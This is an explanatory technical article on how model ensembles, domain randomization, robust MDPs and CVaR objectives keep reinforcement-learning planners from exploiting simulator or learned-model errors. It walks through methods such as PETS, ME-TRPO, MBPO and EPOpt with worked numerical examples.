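# Model ensembles and domain randomization as defenses against exploiting a single simulator

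## Why a plan that works in one simulator can fail in reality

Model ensembles and domain randomization are two methods for choosing actions with predictive models that contain errors. Planning with a single model means looking for the plan that does best in that model. With these methods, the planner looks for a plan that does well in many different models of the same system, so that a mistake in any one model is not enough to make a bad plan look good. Much of the early work comes from robotics, where trials on a real machine take time, require experts and wear out the hardware. Simulation largely avoids these problems, even over a million trials.

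### Simulators, learned models and policies

Here, a model is anything that predicts the result of an action. A simulator is a model that people build by hand, usually from the laws of physics. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, such as the mass of a part, the friction of a floor or the delay before a motor responds. A learned model is a function, often a neural network, fitted to recorded data to predict the next situation from the current one and the action.

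A policy is a rule that chooses actions based on either the current situation alone or the whole history of observations. (A plan, strictly, is a fixed course of action, but the word often covers policies too.) At every step the robot receives a reward, a number its designers chose to express what they want. The policy's return is the total reward over an episode, though many researchers discount later rewards so that they count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return by trial and error. When the trials happen in a simulator, it can compare policies only by their simulated return.

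*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes a controller that worked in simulation but failed on a real robot, a small two-wheeled Khepera. The researchers built the simulator by fitting equations to measurements of the real sensors and motors, then used an evolutionary algorithm to breed small neural networks to drive fast and straight around a walled arena containing four cylinders. In a version of the simulator without random noise, one network scored well by turning the robot exactly ninety degrees every time, which let it circle the arena forever. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees and it could not settle into the loop. Because the network was blind on one side, the robot ended up hitting things.

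The simulator lacked only some jitter, which would have mattered little for many policies. Every simulator has faults of this sort. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces them to physical effects that the builders left out, badly estimated parameters and the division of continuous time into steps. A simulator with too little friction, for instance, can yield motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Ordinary inaccuracy like this reduces performance even if the search did not exploit it. Exploitation occurs when the search finds a plan that scores higher in the model than in reality because it relies on the model's errors, as happened with the ninety-degree turns. Both contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the loss in performance when a policy from simulation runs on the real system.

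### The selection effect with one model

A planner can exploit a model even if the model's scores are correct on average. Suppose a planner uses one model to score K candidate plans that all have the same true return μ. The model's score for plan i is μ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The model is unbiased, since the expected score of any plan picked without looking at the scores equals its true return. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score. That plan's true return is still μ, so its score is too high by an average of E[max eᵢ], the expected value of the largest of the K errors.

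A short calculation bounds that quantity. For any λ > 0,

exp(λ E[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max eᵢ)] ≤ E[exp(λe₁)] + … + E[exp(λe_K)] = K exp(λ²s²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function), and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max eᵢ] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λs²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln K), or about 3.7s for a thousand plans. Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the bound holds even when the errors are not independent.

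It is only an upper bound, and it becomes accurate slowly. An approximation formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an overrating closer to 3.2s for a thousand independent errors.

| Number of plans K | Expected overrating | Bound s√(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 1.5s |
| 30 | 2.0s | 2.6s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 3.7s |
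| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 5.3s |

Going from a thousand plans to a million adds only about 1.6s, so searching more plans makes the problem worse, but more and more slowly, at least when the errors are normally distributed. A model that is usually right but occasionally very wrong can do much more damage than the table suggests.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which showed that a decision maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. The expected shortfall is largest when the options' true values are equal. In the paper's example with three options, it shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a slower decline than the original paper did, with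 a shortfall of 0.54 rather than 0.22 when neighboring options differ by one unit, and 0.07 only when they differ by three.

If every plan has the same true return, the chosen plan falls short of its score, but the planner loses nothing because no other plan was better. Losses come when the model scores some plans more accurately than others. Suppose one plan has a true return of 10 and the model scores it exactly, while a thousand others have a true return of 5 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best score among the thousand will be around 11.5, so the planner will almost always choose a plan that returns 5 over the one that returns 10. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that choosing the highest score can be unboundedly worse than using the best available rule, even when the noise is unbiased.

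The known corrections lower scores according to their uncertainty. Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule, while the 2022 paper subtracts an offset that depends on the noise in that option's score. Both methods require a rough estimate of the error in each plan's score, but a single model gives only one score per plan, with no indication of its error. A set of models at least gives a spread of scores, and much of the case for ensembles depends on how well that spread indicates the error.

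Learned models are especially vulnerable to this failure because their errors tend to be largest where data are sparse, and a search can easily end up there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross from left to right through a small gap in a wall. A strong wind pushes the agent downward in and in front of the gap. The training data come from a random policy and cover the gap poorly, so the model mispredicts the wind in the one place every successful route must pass through. Testing the model on held-out data may not reveal such a fault. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a simple example in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomized historical data, and the analysts split their sample properly. Yet the option that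 scores best in the model lies in a region with little data, and none of its predicted benefit is real.

### Simulation optimization bias

The same effect appears when a policy trains on several simulator settings instead of one. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimization bias. They write J(θ, ξ) for the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, and they treat ξ as a random draw from an underlying distribution. That distribution is unknown, so in practice they sample from one that they specify by hand. The goal is a policy that maximizes J(θ), the average over the whole distribution. Training can only use n sampled settings, so it maximizes the average over those, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

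b = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ).

For any fixed policy, Ĵₙ is an unbiased estimate of J, but b is never negative, again by Jensen's inequality. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this argument to both the optimizer's curse and overfitting in machine learning. Overfitting is a good way to picture it, because the policy fits the peculiarities of the n settings it happened to train on.

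*Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments after an experiment, distinguishes two versions of the curse. The first is the gap between the winner's estimated value and the true value of the best option, and the second is the gap between the winner's estimated value and its own true value. Muratore and colleagues' b measures the first. Someone about to run the policy cares more about the second, which is at least as large because the chosen policy's true value cannot exceed that of the best policy.

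Adding settings shrinks the bias in expectation. A policy's average score over n + 1 settings equals the mean of its n + 1 average scores with each setting left out in turn. A single policy cannot do better across these leave-one-out sets than a separate best policy for each. The expected best score therefore falls or stays the same with each added setting, while the true optimum does not change. In the thousand-plan example, averaging over n independent settings cuts the standard deviation of each score from s to s/√n, so a hundred settings would reduce the overrating from 3.2s to about 0.3s.

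Muratore and colleagues give a toy example in which a person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and chooses the spring's extension to fly as low as possible on average. With 30 sampled planets, the bias is about 0.9 metres of height.

In realistic problems nobody can compute b directly, since that would take the true optimum over infinitely many settings. Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), estimates a related quantity, the optimality gap: how far a given policy falls short of the best one. It works in rounds:

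1. Sample a set of simulator settings and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Sample several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the reference's own settings, with the same starting states and the same sensor noise, and record by how much the reference wins.
4. Resample those differences many times (the statistical bootstrap) to get an upper confidence bound on their average. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, stop; otherwise start again with more settings.

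Each reference policy has trained on the exact settings used in the test, which gives it an advantage over the candidate and makes the estimated gap conservative. If the references are optimal for their settings, the estimated gap equals, in expectation, the candidate's true gap plus the bias b. Both are non-negative, so a small estimate means that both are small. In practice, training often stops at a policy that is only locally best, and the reference then sometimes performs worse than the candidate. When this happens, SPOTA substitutes a better reference if it has one and otherwise sets the difference to zero. This correction is also the method's weakness, because poor references make any candidate look good. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains all the reference policies to judge one candidate.

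The authors tested two tasks on hardware, balancing a ball on a tilting plate and balancing a pole on a cart. Policies trained the ordinary way in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole, while policies from randomized training mostly transferred. Every policy lost more performance on the cart, and the authors suspect the cause is the worn plastic pinion that drives it, whose effects their simulator left out.

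The pinion illustrates a limit that more sampling does not remove. SPOTA's guarantee covers new settings drawn from the training distribution, and Muratore and colleagues say nobody can guarantee that a real system lies within that distribution. As the number of sampled settings n grows, the score on them approaches the average over the distribution, which may still differ from the return on the real robot.

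### The defense and its two lineages

The defense is to score each plan in many plausible models and keep it only if it does well across them. Two lines of research developed this approach from largely different starting points.

One defense began with adding noise to hand-built simulators. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, from 1998, cites studies of how to add noise going back to 1990. Jakobi and colleagues ran their evolutionary search five times at each of three noise levels on each of two tasks, and scored out of ten how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulated behavior. For obstacle avoidance, the average score was 6.2 with no noise, 8 with the noise level they had measured on the robot, and 6.8 with double that level. Realistic noise also scored best on the other task, driving toward a lamp, though the runs were few and the researchers did the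 scoring themselves.

Double noise also produced a new kind of exploitation, because randomness that does not resemble the real system is itself a simulator error that a search can find. One light-seeking network needed the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold. It drove to the lamp in simulation, but on the real robot it jittered from side to side and barely advanced.

Later work randomized the simulator's parameters, which Muratore and colleagues, in their 2021 review, treat as the key difference from the early methods. They credit Mordatch and colleagues with one of the first such transfers to hardware, a 2015 project that planned a small humanoid robot's motions against a finite set of simulators. The practice spread quickly from about 2017 under the name domain randomization, which usually means drawing new parameters from a chosen range at the start of each training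 episode.

The other line of work began with learned models. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 learned a model of its environment and used experience simulated by that model to improve a policy. By 2018, Kurutach and colleagues were training policies on a set of learned models, called an ensemble. They picked a model at random to generate experience and repeatedly refitted the ensemble to new data. The models in an ensemble usually learn from much the same data, so researchers have to make them differ deliberately.

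## How an ensemble of learned models is built

An ensemble of identical learned models would protect no better than a single model. The builder therefore wants members that agree where data are plentiful and differ where the data are consistent with several answers.

### From recordings to predictions

The usual recipe comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. With a selection step that later methods added, it runs as follows:

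1. Run a policy on the real system, at first a random one, and record each step as a situation, an action and the situation that followed.
2. Create several networks with different random starting weights. Give each one its own bootstrap sample, which means drawing N records from the N available with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
3. Have each network output a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the next situation, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for every quantity it predicts.
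4. Train each network by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.
5. Compare the networks on held-out data and keep the best. A common choice is to train seven and keep five.

For a single quantity with recorded value y, maximum likelihood means minimizing (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ². Raising the variance σ² shrinks the first term but increases the second. For a given error y − μ, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. Over many similar records, the predicted variance therefore settles near the average squared error, and the network learns how far off its mean tends to be.

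The selection step removes networks that trained badly, but it can do little about errors in situations that no policy has visited, because the held-out records come from the same runs as the training records. The agent in the windy gap had this problem, and an ensemble of seven networks would have had it too.

### Separating noise from ignorance

Having several Gaussian predictions makes it possible to tell two kinds of uncertainty apart. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, and more data will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data will. If each member is equally likely to make the prediction, the total variance splits exactly:

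total variance = average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ.

The average of the members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict a robot's speed one step ahead on a floor it has crossed many times and on a slope it has rarely crossed. Every member predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second on both surfaces.

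| | Five predicted means | Average variance | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| Slope | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 | 0.0100 | 0.1800 | 0.1900 |

The averaged prediction is 1.0 in both rows, so a planner using only the average would treat the slope and the floor alike. Noise makes up 98% of the variance on the floor, but ignorance makes up 95% on the slope, where more driving should bring the models' means closer together.

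Both estimates can be wrong. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's variance output takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data. The spread of the means measures only how much the members disagree. If all five members predicted a speed of 1.0 for the slope and the true speed was 0.5, the spread would be zero.

PETS applies the same idea to whole plans. It starts 20 simulated copies of the robot from the current situation and assigns each to one of five members. If every copy keeps its member for the whole run, the variance among copies with the same member reflects noise, and the differences between the members' averages reflect ignorance. PETS scores a plan by the average reward over all the copies, without using this distinction. Later methods subtract a penalty for the spread.

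Chua and colleagues tested how much ensembling and predicting a variance each contributed on four simulated control tasks. Ensembles of Gaussian networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. Single Gaussian networks and ensembles of plain networks, which output only a point prediction, were close behind, and a single plain network came last. The single Gaussian network ranked above the plain ensemble overall, so predicting a variance helped at least as much as adding members. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method that learns by trial and error without a model.

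### Training a policy inside the ensemble

PETS has no policy. At every step, it searches for a new sequence of actions and carries out only the first action. Training a policy with an ensemble goes back to ME-TRPO, which Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) presented in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. In similar earlier work, Depeweg and colleagues trained policies on models sampled from a Bayesian neural network, but only with data collected in advance.

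Kurutach and colleagues were responding to a repeated failure with a single learned model. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, the predicted return rose by the end of each round of policy training while the real return fell. They argue that the standard remedies for overfitting are too weak here, because those remedies help only in situations like those in the data, and training moves the policy away from those situations.

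An ensemble's members are plain networks that all train on the same records and differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. During policy training, a randomly chosen member predicts each simulated step.

Drawing a member at random at each step makes one member's error harder to exploit. If one of five members wrongly predicts that a certain stumble throws the robot forward, a policy trained on that member alone could learn to stumble on purpose. With random draws, the faulty member handles the stumble only one time in five, and the other four predict a fall. If the trick needs the faulty member for three steps in a row, it works with probability (1/5)³, or 0.8%. If one member were kept for the whole episode, the same trick would work in a fifth of episodes.

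The experiments fit this account. Kurutach and colleagues compared several ways of simulating a step and found that drawing a member at random each time was the most robust across tasks. When one member was kept for a whole episode, the policy could still overfit to one or more members. Using the mean or median of the members' predictions did not prevent overfitting either, which makes sense because the averaged prediction is in effect a single fixed model with its own errors. In PETS, it made little difference whether a member was redrawn or kept, perhaps because a planner that starts afresh at every step has less opportunity to build on an error.

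Drawing members at random still only averages the score over them. An exploit that scores 100 in the faulty member and 5 in the other four averages 24, which beats a sound plan that scores 10 in all five.

ME-TRPO adds a check against such lopsided gains. After every five policy updates, it runs the policy in each member separately and counts how many show an improvement. Training continues while the share exceeds 70%, which with five members means at least four. If the check keeps failing for 25 updates, the algorithm stops, collects new data on the real system (3,000 steps for most tasks) and retrains the members. The new data come from the latest policy, so they tend to cover the places where it was exploiting the models. In the ME-TRPO experiments, stopping according to the policy's true return worked less well because it was overcautious and led to too little exploration to train good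 models.

ME-TRPO's performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most visibly on the half-cheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot. Across six tasks, it matched the best model-free methods with about a hundredth of the data. The "real" system was itself a physics simulator in every case, and episodes lasted only 100 or 200 steps. ME-TRPO also required more computation. A run took from about 10 hours for Swimmer to about 110 for Ant, mostly to train the ensemble.

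Errors accumulate over long simulated runs, so Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, made the runs much shorter. Their method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), starts each simulated run from a recorded real situation and follows the current policy for a few steps. A randomly chosen Gaussian member of the ensemble predicts each step. This let them use the full 1,000-step versions of the benchmarks. On Ant, MBPO's performance after 300,000 real steps matched SAC's after 3 million.

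Janner and colleagues also tested directly for exploitation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the trained policy's predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate the real return. They credit the short simulated runs for this lack of exploitation, and even one-step runs kept much of the benefit on Hopper. The ensemble alone therefore cannot explain MBPO's good record. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends this idea by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the simulated runs accordingly.

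An ensemble can also make exploitation worse when the planner may choose the most favorable member, because each extra member gives it another chance to find an error it can exploit. Some methods favor optimistic predictions to encourage exploration. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a method can keep favoring the least accurate members and gather mostly worthless experience.

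### What makes the members differ

The most common ways to make ensemble members differ are to give them different starting weights and to train them on resampled data, but builders also use other methods. Each method makes some errors differ between members and leaves other errors common to all of them.

| Source of difference | Errors it can make differ | Errors it leaves in common |
|---|---|---|
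| Starting weights and data order | Guesses where data are sparse | Errors that this kind of network makes from any start |
| Bootstrap samples | Conclusions that rest on a few records | Events missing from the whole dataset |
| Different architectures | Faults of one design, such as smoothing over a sudden impact | Gaps and sensor faults in the data |
| Dropout masks | Predictions that depend on particular units | Errors present under every mask |
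| Separate heads on a shared network | The final step from features to prediction | Anything the shared layers discard |

A bootstrap sample drawn from N records leaves out any given record with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 37% for large N. If the robot slipped exactly once in the dataset, on average about two of the five members will train without that record, so the ensemble may well disagree about slipping. The chance that all five miss it is less than 1%. If the robot never slipped, resampling cannot add a slip to any member's data, and all five may confidently predict a firm grip.

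Using different architectures diversifies the ensemble further, because one kind of network may not make the mistakes that another tends to make. It cannot correct a speed sensor that reads 5% high, because every member will learn the same wrong speeds. Separate heads, which are several output layers on top of one shared network, add little computation. However, if the shared layers produce the same representation for two situations, each head will give the same output for both.

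Dropout is another way to build an ensemble with little computation. It switches off a random selection of a network's units, and each selection, or mask, gives a slightly different model. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, took the idea from domain randomization. They trained one network with dropout and then trained a policy inside it, drawing a new mask at every step. They tested the policy on two simple video games, which they treated as the real system.

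In the car-racing game, a policy trained in an ordinary single model had an average return of 388, compared with 610 with random masks. The gain was far smaller in the other game, where the player dodges fireballs. The average there rose from 849 to 933, with standard deviations around 500. The original work on such learned game worlds had reported higher returns in the fireball game from a single model with increased randomness, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce them.

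The controls in the racing game are more revealing than the headline comparison:

| How the learned model was used in policy training | Average return |
|---|---|
| Dropout-trained network, new mask at every step | 610 |
| Dropout-trained network, all units on | −36 |
| Dropout-trained network, predictions averaged over masks | −53 |
| Ordinary network with slight random noise | 442 |
| Two separate networks, one per episode | 402 |
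| Two separate networks, switching at every step | −77 |

A random policy scores −53. The dropout-trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one, and a policy trained in it with all units on learned nothing useful. Varying the dropout masks made the same kind of network the best training environment tested. Averaging the predictions removed this benefit, as it did in ME-TRPO.

The two separate networks failed because they carry a memory from step to step and each encodes it differently. After a switch, one network receives a memory in the other's encoding. Drawing a new member at every step works only if the members represent the situation in the same way. A result from an ensemble of two is also weak evidence against separately trained members in general.

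*Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) combines dropout with PETS's way of simulating plans. The combined method reached a set level of performance on a pendulum task in three episodes, compared with four for PETS and 58 for MBPO, and needed 39% fewer episodes than PETS on a task in which an arm pushes an object. These figures are averages of only three runs, and results for such methods can vary widely. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses PETS to compare ways of building five-member ensembles. The standard version scored 5,394 ± 1,441 on the half-cheetah.

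### Replacing the ensemble with one smooth value function

In the racing game, adding slight noise to a single model recovered a little of the benefit of an ensemble, so ensembles may help partly by blurring predictions. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) makes a version of this argument for methods like MBPO, which learn a value function, an estimate of the expected return from each situation onward.

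The argument depends on the value function's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the value can change per unit of distance between two situations. If a model's prediction of the next situation is off by a distance d, the resulting error in value is at most L × d. A smoother value function has a smaller L, so the same model error can do less harm. When d is 0.01, for example, the error in value can reach 10 if L is 1,000 but only 1 if L is 100.

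The researchers ran MBPO on a simulated humanoid with four kinds of model: a single plain network, a single Gaussian network, and ensembles of seven of each. The Gaussian ensemble did much better than the rest. Its prediction error was similar to that of the single plain network, but the value function trained with it was much smoother and much less affected by the model's errors. They conclude that choosing members at random and adding Gaussian noise expose the value function to many slightly different next situations, which smooths it indirectly.

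To test this, they kept a single plain network and smoothed the value function directly. For each situation, the method searches for the small change to it that shifts the estimated value most, then penalizes that shift. Over eight runs on each of five tasks, this matched or beat the Gaussian ensemble. On the humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many real steps. It also took 45 hours instead of 60 on a walking task, and 48 instead of 62 on Ant.

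The kind of smoothing mattered. Limiting the Lipschitz constant everywhere helped little on the three hardest tasks, because a value function that is too smooth cannot represent real differences between situations. Using random changes instead of the worst small change helped only slightly on the walking task, so random noise is not enough to replace an ensemble.

These results show that MBPO does not need an ensemble on these tasks and suggest that some of the benefit attributed to uncertainty estimates comes from smoothing. Smoothing does not explain every gain, because PETS also did better with an ensemble on most tasks, even though it plans on predicted rewards alone and has no value function to smooth. MBPO is also a mild test of protection against exploitation, because its short runs and regular supply of new data already limit exploitation. Smoothing limits the damage from a small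 prediction error, but L × d can still be large when the model is badly wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that a single model also provides no disagreement to measure. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy must come from a fixed dataset and no new trials will expose the model's errors.

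## Scoring a plan by its average or by its worst model

A set of models gives each plan several scores, and a planner has to combine them before it can choose. The rule for combining them can decide whether an exploit survives. Suppose that five models score three plans as follows:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 200 | 70 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 68 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 66 | 50 |
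| Model 4 | 40 | 64 | 50 |
| Model 5 | 40 | 62 | 50 |
| Average | 72 | 66 | 50 |
| Average of the two worst | 40 | 63 | 50 |
| Worst | 40 | 62 | 50 |

A planner with only model 1 chooses plan A. If the score of 200 comes from an error and the other four models are right, plan A returns 40 in reality, while plan B would have returned about 65. Averaging, like ME-TRPO's random draws, does not prevent the mistake, since A still averages 72 and B only 66. Scoring each plan by its worst model, or by the average of its two worst, selects B.

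Plan A wins on average whenever model 1 scores it above 170. With n models, if all but one score A at 40 and B averages 66, the faulty score must exceed 40 + 26n for A to win. That threshold is 170 for five models and 2,640 for a hundred. Adding models raises the threshold, but a search that favors large errors may still find one big enough to exceed it.

Under the worst-case rule, a single model cannot make a plan look good, however large its error, but it can make a good plan look bad. If a sixth model wrongly scores B at 30 and agrees with models 2 to 5 about the other plans, the worst-case rule selects C, even though B beats C in every other model. Averaging each plan's three lowest scores still selects B, with 52 against 50 for C and 40 for A.

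### The robust Markov decision process

The worst-case objective looks for the policy with the best return in its own least favorable model:

max over π of min over m in U of J(π, m).

J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π in model m, and U is the uncertainty set, the models over which the planner takes the worst case. With three plans and five models, the planner can fill in a table of returns. A robot that makes hundreds of decisions has far too many possible policies for a table, and U may contain infinitely many models.

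Ordinary planning gets around the first difficulty by working backward from later decisions to earlier ones. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states (situations), its actions, the rewards R(s, a) and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to each next state s′ after action a. With a discount factor γ, the highest achievable value V of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

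V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, extended this method to planners who do not know the transition probabilities exactly. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published a similar approach the same year. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities, and the planner assumes the worst of them:

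V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)].

Suppose a shortcut leads to a state worth 100 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. The long way leads to a state worth 60 for certain. Without discounting, a planner that uses the midpoint probability of 0.65 values the shortcut at 65 and takes it. A planner that uses the robust equation values the shortcut at 50, using the lowest probability of 0.5, and takes the long way.

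This equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities for each state and action can take any value in their set, regardless of the values for other states and actions. Iyengar proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming then carry over. The search for the worst complete model splits into a separate small search for each state and action. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) adds that these small searches are efficient when the sets are convex. Without rectangularity, the problem is in general NP-hard, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) points out.

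### Why rectangular sets are overcautious

Under rectangularity, the worst outcomes can all occur at once. Suppose a robot must cross five patches of floor, exactly one of which is oily. The direct route returns 100 minus 10 for each oily patch. Five models agree on all this but disagree about which patch is oily. Every model predicts a return of 90, so the worst case over the five is also 90.

A rectangular set built from the same models lets each patch behave as it does in the model that is worst for that patch. The set therefore includes a floor with oil on all five patches, which none of the five models describes, and the direct route scores only 50 on it. A detour worth 70 now looks better, so the robot takes it and gives up 20 to guard against that floor. An ensemble planner makes the same mistake if it selects the most pessimistic member's prediction separately at each step.

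The rectangular version also removes any benefit from learning along the way. With the original five models, a robot that slips on the first patch can infer that the other four are dry, but with the rectangular set it learns nothing about the second patch from the first. A policy that looks only at the current state is then good enough, which simplifies the computation but rules out using earlier observations to choose later actions.

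Rigter reviews several less cautious alternatives. One, called "lightning does not strike twice," limits how many of the probabilities can depart from their expected values. Another keeps a finite set of complete models, as an ensemble does, which preserves the fact that only one patch is oily. However, dynamic programming no longer applies, and the computation becomes much harder.

Minimax regret instead compares a policy with the best policy for each model and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is usually less cautious than optimizing for the worst case, but it offers little protection against exploitation. In the table of five models, plan B falls 130 short of plan A in model 1, while plan A is never more than 28 short of the best plan. Minimax regret therefore selects A, because it penalizes B for missing the false score of 200.

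### Averaging over the worst fraction of models

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. At level α, it is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as α shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. With five equally likely models, α = 0.4 gives the average return over the two worst models.

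A general formula also covers values of α that do not correspond to a whole number of models:

CVaR_α(G) = max over w of {w − E[(w − G)⁺]/α},

where G is the return and (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. For plan B at α = 0.4, one choice of w that gives the maximum is 64. Only the score of 62 lies below it, by 2, so the expected shortfall is 2/5 = 0.4 and the result is 64 − 0.4/0.4 = 63, as in the table.

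CVaR is also a kind of worst case. Each of the five models starts with a probability of 0.2, and an imaginary opponent can multiply any of these probabilities by up to 1/α, as long as they still add up to one. With α = 0.4, the limit is 2.5, so a model's probability can rise to at most 0.5. The most damaging choice is to put 0.5 on each of plan B's two worst models, which again gives 63. With α = 0.2, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst model.

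Chow and colleagues extended this equivalence to decisions over time. In their version, the opponent can multiply the probability of any transition by a factor at every step, as long as the product of these factors does not exceed a number η along any possible sequence of events. They proved that the highest expected cost the opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η. With η = 20, for instance, minimizing the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes also minimizes the expected cost under the worst distortion allowed.

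The budget prevents the opponent from making the most harmful change at every step. An opponent that has doubled the probability of four successive slips has used a factor of 16 and cannot double the probability of a fifth. If a rectangular set allowed doubling at every step, the combined factor over ten slips could reach 1,024. But the opponent can only multiply probabilities, so an event with zero probability in the model stays at zero. CVaR therefore gives no protection against a failure that has zero probability in every model in the set.

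This result holds only if the worst fraction is taken over whole episodes. Rigter gives an example in which two random transitions lead to four equally likely outcomes, the worst two with losses of 4 and 2. Over whole episodes, CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of those two, 3. Applied separately at each step, CVaR is 4, because it assumes the bad transition happens both times. This stepwise version is equivalent to a robust decision process with a rectangular set, so it is just as conservative. The best policy for the whole-episode version depends on history, but Chow and colleagues found that it only needs to track the current state and a running CVaR level, which makes dynamic programming possible again.

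### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, used CVaR to train neural network policies on a whole distribution of simulators. The user specifies a probability distribution over parameters such as mass and friction, a number of episodes N and a fraction ε, which plays the role of α. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Draw N parameter settings from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the resulting simulators.
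3. Find the return Q that separates the worst fraction ε of the episodes from the rest.
4. Discard every episode with a return above Q.
5. Update the policy using only the remaining episodes.

The experiments used 240 episodes per iteration, so with ε = 0.1 the policy learned from the worst 24. The researchers updated it with ordinary trust-region policy optimization, which makes actions that led to better-than-expected returns more likely but limits how much the policy changes at once. Learning was unstable when ε was small from the start, probably because a policy trained only on its worst episodes has few good ones to learn from. The researchers therefore began with ε = 1 and switched to the smaller value later.

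The algorithm ranks single episodes, while the objective it approximates ranks simulators by their expected return. An episode can therefore land among the worst 24 through bad luck or because its simulator is hard for the policy. Both kinds of failure matter to someone who has to run the policy, but the algorithm does not distinguish between them.

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran most of their tests on the simulated one-legged hopper. They first trained ordinary policies with the torso mass fixed at 3, 6 or 9. Each policy became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. An EPOpt policy trained on masses drawn from a bell curve around 6 did well at every mass from 3 to 9, with almost no loss of performance.

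A larger experiment varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together, then tested each policy on a grid of settings:

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many models, ε = 1 (plain average) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Many models, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
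| Many models, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Many models, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many models, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

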